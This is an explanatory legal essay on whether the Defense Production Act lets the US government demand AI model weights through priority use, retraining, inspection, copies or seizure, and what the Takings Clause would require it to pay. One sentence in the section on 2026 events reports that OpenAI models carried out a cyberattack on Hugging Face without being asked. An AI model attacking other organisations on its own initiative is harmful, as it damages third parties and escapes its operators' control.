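# The Defense Production Act, the Takings Clause and Government Access to AI Model Weights

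## Model weights, forms of government access, and the two bodies of law

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Neither was written with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, but lawyers now have to apply both to an AI model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. They have to work out whether the federal government could compel a developer, the company that trained a model and holds its weights, to hand them over, open them to inspection or put them to the government's use, and what the government would owe if it did. No court has decided whether the government can compel access to weights at all. The answers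 depend largely on what exactly officials demand, which in turn depends on what weights are and what a person can do with them.

### What weights are

A modern language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. A computer turns the user's text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by the weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer, which does much the same with different weights. In its simplest form, one layer computes y = f(Wx), where x is the incoming list, W is a table of weights and f is a fixed function. The last layer gives a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The computer picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Changing the numbers in W changes how the same program behaves on the same machine.

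Training determines those numbers. The developer starts with random values, has the network predict the next fragment in a vast body of text, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network predicts well. Later rounds use smaller sets of examples and graded answers to teach it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

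Training a model produces a set of files containing its weights. *The classified frontier* (2026), a newsletter essay on government use of AI, describes them as arrays of billions of numbers. At two bytes per number, 500 billion weights fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a federal approval system for advanced AI, put the cost of training the most capable models of that year at over a hundred million dollars, and counted the "massive potential rewards for model theft" among the industry's dangers. A thief or a government that obtains the files avoids nearly all of that expense.

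Programmers write source code, and other programmers can read it line by line. Model weights are numbers set by training, and nobody can read through them to find what the model learned about chemistry or about refusing requests. The code that runs a large model is fairly short, and it produces gibberish without the trained weights. The weights are also useless to someone who does not know how the network fits together, so an official who wanted a working model would have to ask for some code and documentation as well.

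Weights are also distinct from the training data, the text, images and code from which the model learned. A model can reproduce some passages that appeared often in the data, but the weights file is not an archive of it. Someone who had only the data would have to pay to repeat the training run.

Customers normally buy a service. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers or a cloud company's. Customers send in text, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another, and they get answers back but never receive the weights. The developer also gives the model standing instructions, uses filters to catch some requests, and sets terms in a contract. The contract usually contains usage restrictions, which forbid some uses of the model. The developer can also replace the model with a newer one or close a customer's account.

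### What a copy adds to paid access

The government already buys a good deal of AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a national security directive, the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks. But an agency that buys AI depends on its supplier's continued cooperation. Trump addressed this dependence in NSPM-11, a June 2026 memorandum on military AI. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, it bars vendors from modifying a system that troops depend on unless the government approves first. This rule limits what the supplier may do but does not transfer the model weights to the government.

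An agency with its own copy of the weights, enough computing power and no binding license can use the model without anyone's cooperation. It can keep running the model after the contract ends, on questions the developer never sees. It can also train the model further, and weakening a model's refusals takes far less computing power than the original training did. Its researchers can study the model's internal computations as well as its outputs. It can give the weights to a contractor or an ally. If the agency returns its copy, nobody can prove that it kept no others. This is a serious problem for a company that regards its weights as a trade secret, because a trade secret's value depends on its secrecy.

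The advantage has limits. A copy of the weights does not include later improvements, and developers keep releasing stronger models, so an agency with one copy and no continuing relationship with the developer would fall behind. It would also need the chips and engineers to run the model.

OpenAI has already done something close to handing its model weights over to the government, by agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that the company would work with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from three national laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported in August 2025 that Venado, by then on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model and that its planned uses included the study of plutonium aging. *The classified frontier* reports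 that an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed guards, brought the weights in locked metal briefcases in May 2025 because the network has no outside connection.

Delivering the weights in briefcases does not establish who controls the model. A license can forbid the host to copy, alter or examine weights stored on its own machines, and Los Alamos announced a partnership, not a transfer of ownership. A compelled transfer could therefore change where the weights are stored without changing the holder's rights, or change those rights without moving the weights.

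### Six forms of access

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein also argued, in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), that the legal answer depends on what the government is asking for. Writing about a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, he distinguished between demands for priority, freedom from contract limits, and retraining. These demands stop short of access to the weights themselves, which the government could also seek to inspect, copy or possess.

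1. Priority use. The government uses the developer's ordinary service but goes to the front of the line. Example: demand surges during a military crisis, and the developer must answer a Navy logistics office's queries before those of its commercial customers. The Navy gets the same product as everyone else, only sooner.

2. Unrestricted use. The government uses the same model without the developer's usage restrictions. Example: an intelligence agency runs the model over bulk records about Americans although the standard contract forbids mass surveillance. The weights stay as they were, so the model may still refuse some requests because of its training.

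3. Retraining. The developer must change the model itself. Example: its engineers put the model through further training until it stops refusing to help select targets for autonomous weapons. The result is a new set of weights, and the order conscripts people's work as well as a product.

4. Inspection. Government personnel examine the weights on the developer's systems and leave without them. Example: federal testers spend a month at the developer's offices, measuring how the network's internal activity changes when someone asks it to write malware.

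5. A copy. The developer delivers the weights and keeps its own. Example: a courier carries an encrypted drive to a government laboratory, while the developer goes on selling the model to the public.

6. Exclusive possession. The government takes the weights and shuts the developer out. Example: officials remove the files and order the company to delete every other copy, including those on rented servers. Its customers lose the service that afternoon.

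The list runs roughly from the mildest demand to the harshest, though a developer might order some demands differently. For example, it might prefer letting inspectors in for a month to training a model to do what its own staff consider wrong.

Unrestricted use and retraining are the easiest forms of access to confuse, because officials might describe either as removing a model's guardrails. Unrestricted use removes contract terms that bind the customer, while retraining changes the refusals trained into the weights. Rozenshtein expected the government to argue that dropping the contract terms leaves the product unchanged, and Anthropic to answer that the terms are part of what it sells. He found a retrained model much easier to classify as a new product.

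There is no sharp line between inspection and ordinary testing. An agency can learn a lot about a model's hacking skill by querying it through the API, without any access to the weights. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, calls for a classified process to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities. The Next Web described the order's reviews as voluntary. Whether such work counts as inspection in the sense used here depends on whether the testers examine the model's internals or only query it.

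Because model weights are a file, the government can copy them without taking exclusive possession. Unlike the owner of a truck taken by the Army, the owner of copied weights still has the original and can keep doing business with it, but has lost secrecy and control. Rules developed for trucks, steel and land do not explicitly address that loss.

Real demands could combine these forms. Officials might order a developer to retrain a model and then deliver it, or to hand over a copy and lend the engineers who can make it run. They could also limit a demand to ninety days, though a time limit matters more for priority use than for a file that someone has already studied. Orders that only restrain a company fall outside the list. For example, the Commerce Department temporarily limited exports of Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods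 to justice system*), but the restriction did not itself give the government possession of anything.

### Authority and compensation

When a developer agrees to a deal, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos, the contract permits the government's access and sets the price. When the government compels a transfer, there is no such agreement, and its authority to take the weights and any compensation it owes are separate legal questions.

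Federal officials have no general power to give orders to private companies. They need a statute that covers what they want or, more controversially, a power that the Constitution gives the president directly. Title I of the DPA lets the government have its orders filled first, which may or may not include a demand for the weights file. Lawyers have to determine separately for each form of access whether Congress has authorized it.

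The Takings Clause determines whether the Constitution requires the government to pay for access to model weights. The analysis focuses on the owner's loss: whether the weights are property, whether the government has taken them, and what they were worth. The government may owe little further compensation if it pays the normal price for priority use, but it could owe a very large amount if it takes exclusive possession of a company's main product.

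The Fifth Amendment's command, "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation," sets a condition on the power to take property, but the power itself must come from another source. Being willing to pay therefore does not authorize the government to take property, just as buying insurance does not give a driver a license. If it did, any official with a budget could requisition any business in the country, and Congress would lose its say over which property the government takes and its control of the public money spent on it.

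Suppose a cabinet secretary orders a developer to deliver a copy of its weights and offers a billion dollars. If no statute or constitutional power supports the order, the offer does not make it lawful, even if a billion is exactly what a court would have awarded. If a statute does support the order, the developer must deliver the weights but may still sue for more if it thinks a billion is too little. Congress might also validly authorize a short inspection that a court would not consider a taking, in which case the government would have authority to inspect without a duty to pay.

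The two bodies of law can influence each other in limited ways. A judge reading a vague statute may doubt that Congress meant to authorize seizures that would cost the Treasury billions. A judge may also take a statute's provision for payment as a hint that Congress expected officials to take property. Both arguments are about how to read the statute, so they help to answer the question of authority but do not replace it.

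If the government lacks authority to demand a developer's model weights, a court has a reason to stop the transfer. A right to compensation normally gets the developer only money, often after the transfer, and money is a poor substitute once outsiders have seen a secret. A developer would therefore want to argue lack of authority first and quickly. It might also raise other constitutional objections. Rozenshtein notes that forced retraining could prompt a free speech claim, and considers that question unsettled.

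### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until 2026 these questions were mostly hypothetical. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms. The worry then was what developers would refuse to do for the military, but over the summer it spread to what their models might do unasked. In July OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, and by mid-September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for more government oversight, as Boak (2026) reported in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*. President Trump replied on September 14 in a post that KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* reproduces: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Four days later Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool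 Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported for Fox News that Trump counted the DPA and existing national security laws among the powers that already let the federal government rein in AI threats. Phillips also reported that experts warned such tools were untested against the most advanced models, and that the Act was due to expire in December. Trump's claim is a broad one about power over companies and their products, and it would take much more argument to establish a right to any particular form of access, let alone to the weights. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described an unpublished administration framework as de facto licensing of AI models.

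## How orders work under Title I of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that three of the original seven titles remain. Title III lets the government offer companies money, and Title VII contains definitions and assorted powers, including the power to demand information. To compel a developer to supply something, an official would start with Title I, which grants the priority power.

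### What section 101 authorizes

Title I's main powers are in section 101 (50 U.S.C. 4511). Under section 101(a), the president may require a company to perform contracts or orders that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before all its others. This power does not cover employment contracts, so officials cannot use it to order an engineer to take a job.

Section 101(a) lets the president require any person he finds capable of filling a government order to accept and perform it. Otherwise, a supplier could defeat this priority by declining the order. The requirement can apply even to a company that has never sold to the government.

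The president may also allocate materials, services and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such ..." as he thinks necessary or appropriate. He can do this without the government buying anything. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, officials can make a company set aside capacity for future orders, direct it to do or stop doing something with its supplies, or cap the amount of a material that goes to a particular use. For example, they could tell a steel mill to keep a tenth of its August output free for defense orders.

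These powers do not depend on a war or a declared emergency. Section 101(d) requires agencies to write rules for both emergency and nonemergency conditions. The Act's definition of national defense also extends beyond the armed forces to energy production, space, homeland security, disaster preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" has made the Act a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. Much of that complaint concerns subsidies under Title III, but the same definition governs Title I.

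### When officials need a "scarce and critical" finding

Title I requires the president to make two findings for only some of its uses, but summaries often present them as required for every use. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), for example, states that he may not use Title I at all without them. The first finding is that the material is "scarce and critical" and that the national defense depends on it. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting normal civilian distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship.

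Section 101(b) requires both findings only when the government uses its powers "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". An order that puts one buyer ahead of a supplier's other customers does not normally do that. Congress added the subsection in 1953, as it was dismantling the Korean War controls, and was concerned with rationing of the whole market. The Defense Department has long estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year, and it does not ask the president to declare each item scarce.

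The Interior Department's December 2026 rule on procedures for energy orders under the Act also follows the narrower reading. According to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026), the department may not use an allocation to control general civilian distribution unless the secretary makes written findings and the president approves them. The rule's general duty to accept rated orders does not carry that condition.

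The confusion may come partly from section 101(c), which gives the president a separate power to maximize domestic energy supplies. Under that power, the president must find that the supplies are scarce, critical and essential even to give a single contract priority.

The Navy could therefore demand priority use of an AI model without any finding of scarcity. A federal plan to ration access to advanced models among hospitals, banks and software companies looks much more like control of general distribution, if access to a model counts as a material at all. Very large orders are harder to classify. If the government claimed nine-tenths of a dominant supplier's capacity, ordinary customers would not get enough, and the supplier could argue that officials had taken control of the market through a purchase order. Section 101(b) sets no threshold for how large an order must be to count as control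 of the market.

### A rated order from signature to delivery

Suppose a Navy logistics office wants six months of priority use and the developer would rather not provide it. The office would use the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of Commerce Department regulations at 15 C.F.R. part 700. The Congressional Research Service describes it as the most frequently used of the Title I rules.

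The president does not have to sign each order, because Executive Order 13603, which President Obama issued in 2012, delegates the section 101 powers to cabinet departments by type of resource. Agriculture has food, Health and Human Services has health resources, Transportation has civil transportation, Defense has water, and Commerce has everything not assigned elsewhere. AI services have no category of their own, so they would presumably fall to Commerce. Energy resources belonged to the Energy Department until President Trump amended the delegations in September 2026 to let Interior and Energy each act independently, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

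For a military program, the 2012 order also requires the secretary of defense to have determined in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Commerce has authorized the Defense Department to place rated orders for its own programs, so in practice a Navy contracting officer can sign an order for a program that the Pentagon has already approved.

The document itself looks much like an ordinary purchase order with four additions:

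- a priority rating, which consists of the letters DO or DX and a symbol for the program, such as A1 for aircraft
- a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count)
- the signature of someone authorized to place rated orders
- a statement that the recipient must follow the priorities regulations

All DO orders rank equally and take priority over unrated orders. DX orders take priority over both, and the Pentagon reserves them for a few programs that the secretary or deputy secretary of defense has chosen.

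The developer has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. Interior's energy rule sets the same limits. For certain emergency preparedness orders, the Commerce regulations let officials require an answer within twelve hours, or six if the disaster has already happened. Interior's rule gives two days in an emergency.

A supplier must reject a rated order if it cannot deliver by the date requested, but it must then offer the earliest date it can meet. It cannot reject the order because it has promised the capacity to a commercial customer. It must also reject a new DO order that would delay a rated order it has already accepted, but it must reject a new DX order only if the work would delay an earlier DX order.

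A company may reject an order on a few other grounds. The two most important for a developer are that the buyer will not meet the developer's regularly established terms of sale or payment, and that the order is for an item the developer does not supply or a service it does not perform. A limited exemption also covers things that a company makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. None of these grounds applies to the Navy's request for ordinary service if the Navy pays the normal rate and accepts the normal terms. A developer could invoke the first ground against a demand to drop usage restrictions, and the second against a demand for weights it has never delivered to anyone. A company cannot refuse an order merely because it objects to the customer.

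Once the developer accepts the order, it must rearrange its other work as needed to meet the delivery date. It must also pass the rating on to its suppliers. If it rents computers from a cloud company and needs more of them for the Navy's work, it places its own rated order with the cloud company, which may have to do the same with a chip supplier. A rated order can therefore reach businesses that have never dealt with the Navy. If the developer expects to be late, it must tell the Navy and give a new date. It can ask Commerce for an adjustment or an exception, but it normally has to keep complying while officials consider the request.

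### Price and penalties

Title I contains no formula for the price of a rated order, but section 707 forbids a supplier to charge more for one, or to impose different terms, than it would for generally comparable orders. If the developer sells the same volume of queries to a bank for $3 million, it cannot charge the Navy $5 million because the Navy's order is urgent. The government also has no right to pay only $1 million, since the supplier can insist on its established terms. Section 104 bars officials from using the Act to impose wage or price controls unless Congress first approves them by joint resolution.

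Priority use thus looks more like a compulsory sale than a seizure. The developer mainly loses its choice of customer and the goodwill of the customers it makes wait. Comparison with other orders is difficult when a product has no market. No developer publishes a list price for a copy of its best model's weights, so the two sides would have to negotiate one, and the regulations do not explain what happens if they cannot agree.

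A person who willfully disobeys Title I, or a rule or order under it, commits a crime punishable under Section 103 by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A general sentencing statute raises the maximum fine for an organization to $200,000 for misdemeanors of this grade, but either amount is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The government can also ask a court for an injunction ordering compliance. Executives would probably worry more about the prison term than the fine, and the company more about the injunction.

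### Who pays when a compelled order causes harm

A developer that fills a Navy order first may break its commitments to other customers. Section 707 protects it from damages or penalties for any act or failure to act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with a rule, regulation or order under the DPA, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This gives a company a good reason to obey first and litigate afterwards. It also means the company can't justify defying a doubtful order by claiming that obedience would expose it to ruinous suits from its customers.

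The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit extended the protection to delays caused by informal government pressure in *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976). Eastern had ordered about a hundred jets, and many arrived late because the Vietnam War was absorbing engines, parts and labor. For much of the military work, the government had asked for priority without issuing formal orders. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million, but the appeals court reversed the verdict. It reasoned that officials had long preferred to seek cooperation before using their formal powers, and that a manufacturer should not lose its defense because it complied with an informal request. The manufacturer still had to show that the military's priority had caused the delays.

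The decision matters for AI companies because much of their contact with the government is in meetings and phone calls. A developer that gave a hospital chain the lowest priority at the Pentagon's request could cite it in its defense. But other circuits do not have to follow the Fifth Circuit, and the officials in *Eastern* were asking for something they could have ordered. If Title I would not support a formal order for the weights, a developer that handed them over after an informal request would have a much weaker claim to the same defense.

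In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held, by six votes to two, that the government did not have to reimburse two companies for settling lawsuits over a product it had ordered under the DPA. In the 1960s the government used the DPA to have chemical manufacturers produce Agent Orange, a herbicide for use in Vietnam, to its specifications. Veterans later sued the manufacturers over their illnesses, and in 1984 the manufacturers settled for $180 million. Hercules and a smaller company, Wm. T. Thompson, then asked the government to reimburse their shares. The Court read section 707 as providing a defense against liability but no implied promise of reimbursement. It also found no such promise in the contracts, partly because federal law generally forbids officials to take on open-ended debts that Congress has not funded.

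The companies might have done better to fight the claims than to settle, because courts later dismissed the claims of veterans who had stayed out of the settlement, on the ground that the manufacturers had followed government specifications. Even so, a developer under a compelled order would be unwise to assume that the government will cover the cost of lawsuits over how it uses the model. Public Law 85-804 allows agencies to promise indemnity for some unusually hazardous work, but the company has to get that promise into the contract. *Hercules* was a contract dispute, and the Court did not decide whether compelled production could be a taking.

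### How presidents have used Title I

The government used Title I most intrusively during the Korean War. The National Production Authority, a new agency within Commerce, restricted civilian use of scarce metals, and from July 1951 the Controlled Materials Plan allocated steel, copper and aluminum. Each quarter, officials estimated how much metal the mills would produce and divided it among military and civilian programs. Manufacturers received allotments, and mills filled the orders that carried an allotment number. A carmaker with cash and willing buyers could still be unable to get steel. The plan controlled general distribution in the full sense. Price and wage ceilings came from a different title of the Act, which has since lapsed.

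Use of these powers then became routine, and most Pentagon contracts for weapons and equipment carry a DO rating. Suppliers usually notice the rating only when two orders compete for the same parts. Agencies place these orders with companies that already want the business, so the large number of rated orders is poor evidence of how Title I works against a company that resists.

The COVID-19 pandemic brought the Act back to public attention. In April 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services placed a $489.4 million rated contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators, after President Trump had publicly ordered the company to give the work priority. General Motors was already preparing to build them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to keep some respirators, masks and gloves from leaving the country. Both the Trump and Biden administrations used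 priority ratings for vaccine work, and the Biden administration used them to speed up infant formula production in 2022. The General Motors contract shows that the government can direct a company to work outside its usual trade, but also that it pays the company for that work. No supplier litigated the limits of "capable" performance to judgment.

In March 2026 the Energy Department used the Act to order Sable Offshore, a Texas oil company, to resume moving oil from platforms off Santa Barbara through a pipeline that had been shut since it ruptured in 2015. The company wanted the restart but California officials had opposed it, so the legal dispute the order invites is whether a Title I order displaces state law. An AI developer facing a demand for weights would differ from Sable because the developer itself would be resisting the order. The Sable order is still relevant to AI because it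 treated Title I as authority to direct how a company runs a particular facility, which is a larger claim than authority to require that certain orders for goods be filled first.

### Paying companies under Title III

The government can often get what it wants by offering money, which companies are free to refuse. Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand the supply of things needed for national defense. In October 2026, for instance, the administration announced up to $150 million for refineries, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

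Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027. Title III also has procedural limits. The president generally has to determine that certain conditions exist, and section 303 purchases and subsidies totaling more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall normally need an act of Congress. These limits would matter for a frontier model, whose price could easily exceed $50 million. Still, a purchase commitment avoids most disputes about compulsion because the developer can negotiate the terms or decline.

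### The expiry date and H.R. 7688

Most of the DPA is temporary. Congress has renewed provisions of it at least 53 times since 1950, and let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again from October to November 2025. A November 2025 law extended the Act to January 30, 2026, and the annual defense bill then extended it to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

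Congress has since replaced that September date, though some accounts still give it. An amendment in the Congressional Record (2026) for September 1 changes the date in section 717(a) of the Act to December 11, 2026. The amendment was part of a temporary spending law that the Senate passed 90–6 and the House passed 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and Trump signed it the next day.

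On December 8, House appropriators introduced another stopgap to fund the government until March 19, 2027. The table of contents in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) does not name the DPA, although it has a division for "other matters". *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027* (Smith, 2026) reported the same day that the Senate wanted a larger package that included the annual defense bill. The DPA was therefore still due to expire on December 11, and the defense bill was an obvious place for a renewal because Congress had used it to renew the act before.

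If section 101 expires without renewal, officials can no longer use it to issue new orders. Section 707 is one of four provisions that do not expire, so a company that obeyed an earlier order would keep the defense it provides.

The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which would extend the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, and in June a member filed much the same text with the House Rules Committee (2026) as an amendment to the defense bill. According to the Congressional Research Service, H.R. 7688 would limit Title I to a national emergency declared by the president, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.

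The bill's wording is narrower than that description. It would put the emergency condition in section 101(b), next to the scarcity findings, so the condition would apply only when the government controls general distribution in the civilian market. It would also limit such control to a year, with one possible extension of 180 days. Under the committee-approved text, the Navy could still place a rated order with a developer without any declared emergency. A court might favor the broader description if Congress adopted it in explaining the bill, but the wording is fairly clear. The condition also would not be hard to satisfy. Presidents keep dozens of national emergencies in force at a time, and Interior relied on a declared energy emergency when it issued its December rule without first proposing it.

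Some of the bill's smaller changes would affect ordinary rated orders more. It would delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the president would have to decide that an order is necessary, and it would raise the maximum fine in section 103 to $100,000. It would also let agencies waive or revise their regulations to speed up the procurement of "critical technologies", which could plausibly include AI models. A supplier's grounds for rejecting an order are in those regulations, not in section 101, so an agency might try to use this power to waive them.

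## Whether Title I can compel a transfer of model weights

A rated order for priority use makes a developer sell its ordinary service sooner. An order for the weights would make it deliver something its customers never receive, and Congress did not mention model weights, or anything much like them, in Title I. Government lawyers would have to assemble the authority from general words, probably like this:

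1. Weights fall within the Act because they are "materials", "technical information" or a "critical technology item".
2. The president may require any capable company to accept a defense order, so he may require a developer to accept an order for its weights.
3. Alternatively, he may allocate the weights, and may do so "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate.

A developer could dispute every step, though some of its objections are much better than others.

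### Whether weights are "materials"

Section 702 (50 U.S.C. 4552) of the U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) defines "materials" to include "any raw materials (including minerals, metals, and advanced processed materials)" and "commodities, articles, components (including critical components), products, and items of supply". A separate clause adds "any technical information or services ancillary to the use of any such materials" or of the other listed goods.

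The word "products" best supports the government's position, since people ordinarily call what a company makes its product. The word "includes" also suggests that the list is not exhaustive.

The developer would answer that courts read a general word in light of the words around it, which here are minerals, metals, components and supplies, all physical goods. It could cite *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), in which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that "articles" in a trade statute meant material things and so did not cover digital models of teeth that a company had sent from Pakistan to Texas over the internet. But that case concerned a different statute, and officials could ask for the weights on a physical drive.

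Mehra (2025) makes a broader version of the same objection in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. She argues that presidents have used the Act to secure tangible supplies, and that this history should guide its interpretation even though Congress defined critical infrastructure to include "cyber-based" systems. That argument goes too far if it puts everything digital outside Title I, since, as Rozenshtein notes, agencies regularly use priority ratings for software and IT services. The "cyber-based" wording does not help the government much either, because it concerns why officials may use the Act, not what they may demand.

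"Technical information" looks like a closer match, because a weights file consists entirely of information. But the information must be "ancillary" to the use of something else, as calibration data are to the use of a radar. If the Navy orders a model's weights, they are the main thing it wants. The government could say that the weights are ancillary to the use of its computers, but the Navy would buy the computers to run the model, so the computers would be ancillary to the model.

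"Ancillary" probably describes both "technical information" and "services", because courts usually apply a phrase at the end of a short parallel list to everything in the list. The government could reply that it describes only "services", but then the definition would cover every formula, blueprint and line of source code in the country. The ancillary clause would help the government more once it lawfully possessed a model, because the code and documentation needed to run the weights are the sort of information the clause covers.

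Commerce's own rules use a broader definition. The *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines an "item" to include a "product of any kind, technical information, process, or service", and does not require the information to be ancillary to anything. This definition helps a contracting officer complete the paperwork, but a department cannot expand a statute by regulation.

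The president could also designate frontier AI a "critical technology", which means "any technology designated by the President to be essential to the national defense". Congress put almost no limit on that choice. But a "critical technology item" means "materials directly employing, derived from, or utilizing a critical technology", so the weights would qualify only if they were already materials. The allocation power covers only "materials, services, and facilities". A designation would therefore show that the weights matter to national defense, but it would not bring them under Title I.

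The designation is more useful in combination with the definition of "services", which covers "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" the development, delivery or use of a critical technology item. It also covers effort for other national defense programs. Running a model for the Navy is plainly a service under this definition. Handing over the weights also takes some effort, because the file has to be copied, but the copying is only a means of delivering the weights and does not make the transfer a service.

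A developer that won all these arguments could still be required to accept an order for its weights, because the power to require acceptance applies to "contracts or orders" and Congress did not say what they must be for. The definitions matter most for allocation, but they also matter to Commerce, whose delegated authority covers only the resources the president has assigned to it. The government has a fair chance of persuading a court that weights are the kind of thing Title I covers. It would have more trouble showing that Title I lets it make a company hand them over.

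### An order for something the developer does not sell

An order under section 101(a) is the government's most direct route to a copy of the model weights. A developer is plainly "capable" of filling such an order, since it can duplicate a file in an afternoon, and the section does not limit orders to goods that the recipient normally sells.

James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, examined the wording in *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), well before the dispute over Anthropic. He thought it clear that a company must put existing defense contracts first, but he was less sure that the government could force a new contract on it, particularly for a product the company does not ordinarily make. The subsection opens with "performance under contracts or orders", and "under" suggests that a contract already exists. The later phrase "require acceptance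 and performance" suggests that the president can impose one. Baker concluded that a lawyer could read the language either way.

His doubt about new contracts seems overstated. If the power covered only existing contracts, the word "acceptance" would be almost redundant, since the supplier would already have accepted them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* also describes Title I as a power to require businesses "to prioritize and accept contracts".

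A more serious doubt is whether the government can require a company to accept a contract for something it does not ordinarily make. Baker reported that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, seemed to say on their websites that it can. He thought the delegation of presidential authority in Executive Order 13603 also supported that reading. But agencies' descriptions of their own powers carry limited weight, and the pandemic did not settle the question, because companies such as General Motors and Merck took on unfamiliar products by arrangement with firms that already made them. Baker thought that if Congress meant to compel production outside a company's usual line, it "ought to be clearly stated in the law".

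A developer's more concrete objection is the exception in Commerce's rules, at 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c)(2), "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed". A developer that sells access through an API would say that it supplies answers and has never supplied weights. The government would reply that the developer supplies the model, and that the Navy only wants it delivered in another form. The developer's argument is stronger, because weights are a different product from answers, just as a turbine is a different product from the electricity a power company sells.

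The exemption in paragraph (c)(3) for items a company makes only for its own use fits weights well, because a developer produces them and then uses them to run its service. However, a supplier that has sold some of an item in the past two years must accept rated orders up to the quantity it sold, or up to the same share of its production if that is greater. This limit still protects most of a spare parts supplier's output, but a developer that had sold a single copy of its weights would have to accept an order for one copy, which is all the government needs.

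OpenAI delivered its o3 model to Los Alamos in May 2025, within that period. The company could argue that it lent the model to a partner rather than selling it, or that an order for its newest model concerns a different item. Both arguments are reasonable, but OpenAI would find it harder than other developers to claim that it does not supply weights at all. Developers whose models run on cloud companies' machines could face a milder version of the same problem, depending on what their hosting contracts allow.

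All these grounds for rejection apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department could direct a developer to accept the order. That would remove the regulatory objection but not the statutory one, because Commerce cannot direct a company to do something that section 101 does not authorize.

An earlier edition of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* stated that a person must fill rated orders "for items that the person normally supplies". Commerce amended the section in 2014, and by 2016 it no longer contained that phrase. The government could argue that the deletion was meant to broaden the rule, but Commerce kept the exception for items not supplied, so the change may have been only editorial.

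The Transportation Department's parallel rule, eCFR's *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders*, has a narrower exception for services. It applies only if the supplier cannot perform the service, whereas Commerce's applies if the supplier does not perform it. Under the Transportation rule, a trucking company could have to provide a service it has never offered. The two departments have read the same statute differently, so Commerce could probably narrow its exception by amending its rules. Until it does, a developer that has never supplied its weights to others has a sound basis for rejecting a rated order for them.

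### Allocating a file

If a rated order fails, the government can turn to an allocation order. eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires a recipient to comply with every such order and has the practical advantage of making no exception for items the company does not supply. A company that cannot fully comply must explain why and do what it can.

Baker called the language of the allocation power "broad, if not breathtaking". He wrote that the executive branch appeared not to have used it since the Korean War, except to designate civilian aircraft for use in emergencies, though the 2020 restrictions on exports of masks and gloves also relied on it. Companies have therefore had few occasions to test what "manner", "conditions" and "extent" mean. One likely challenge Baker listed is that the power has lapsed through disuse, but federal courts hardly ever accept that argument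 about a statute Congress keeps renewing.

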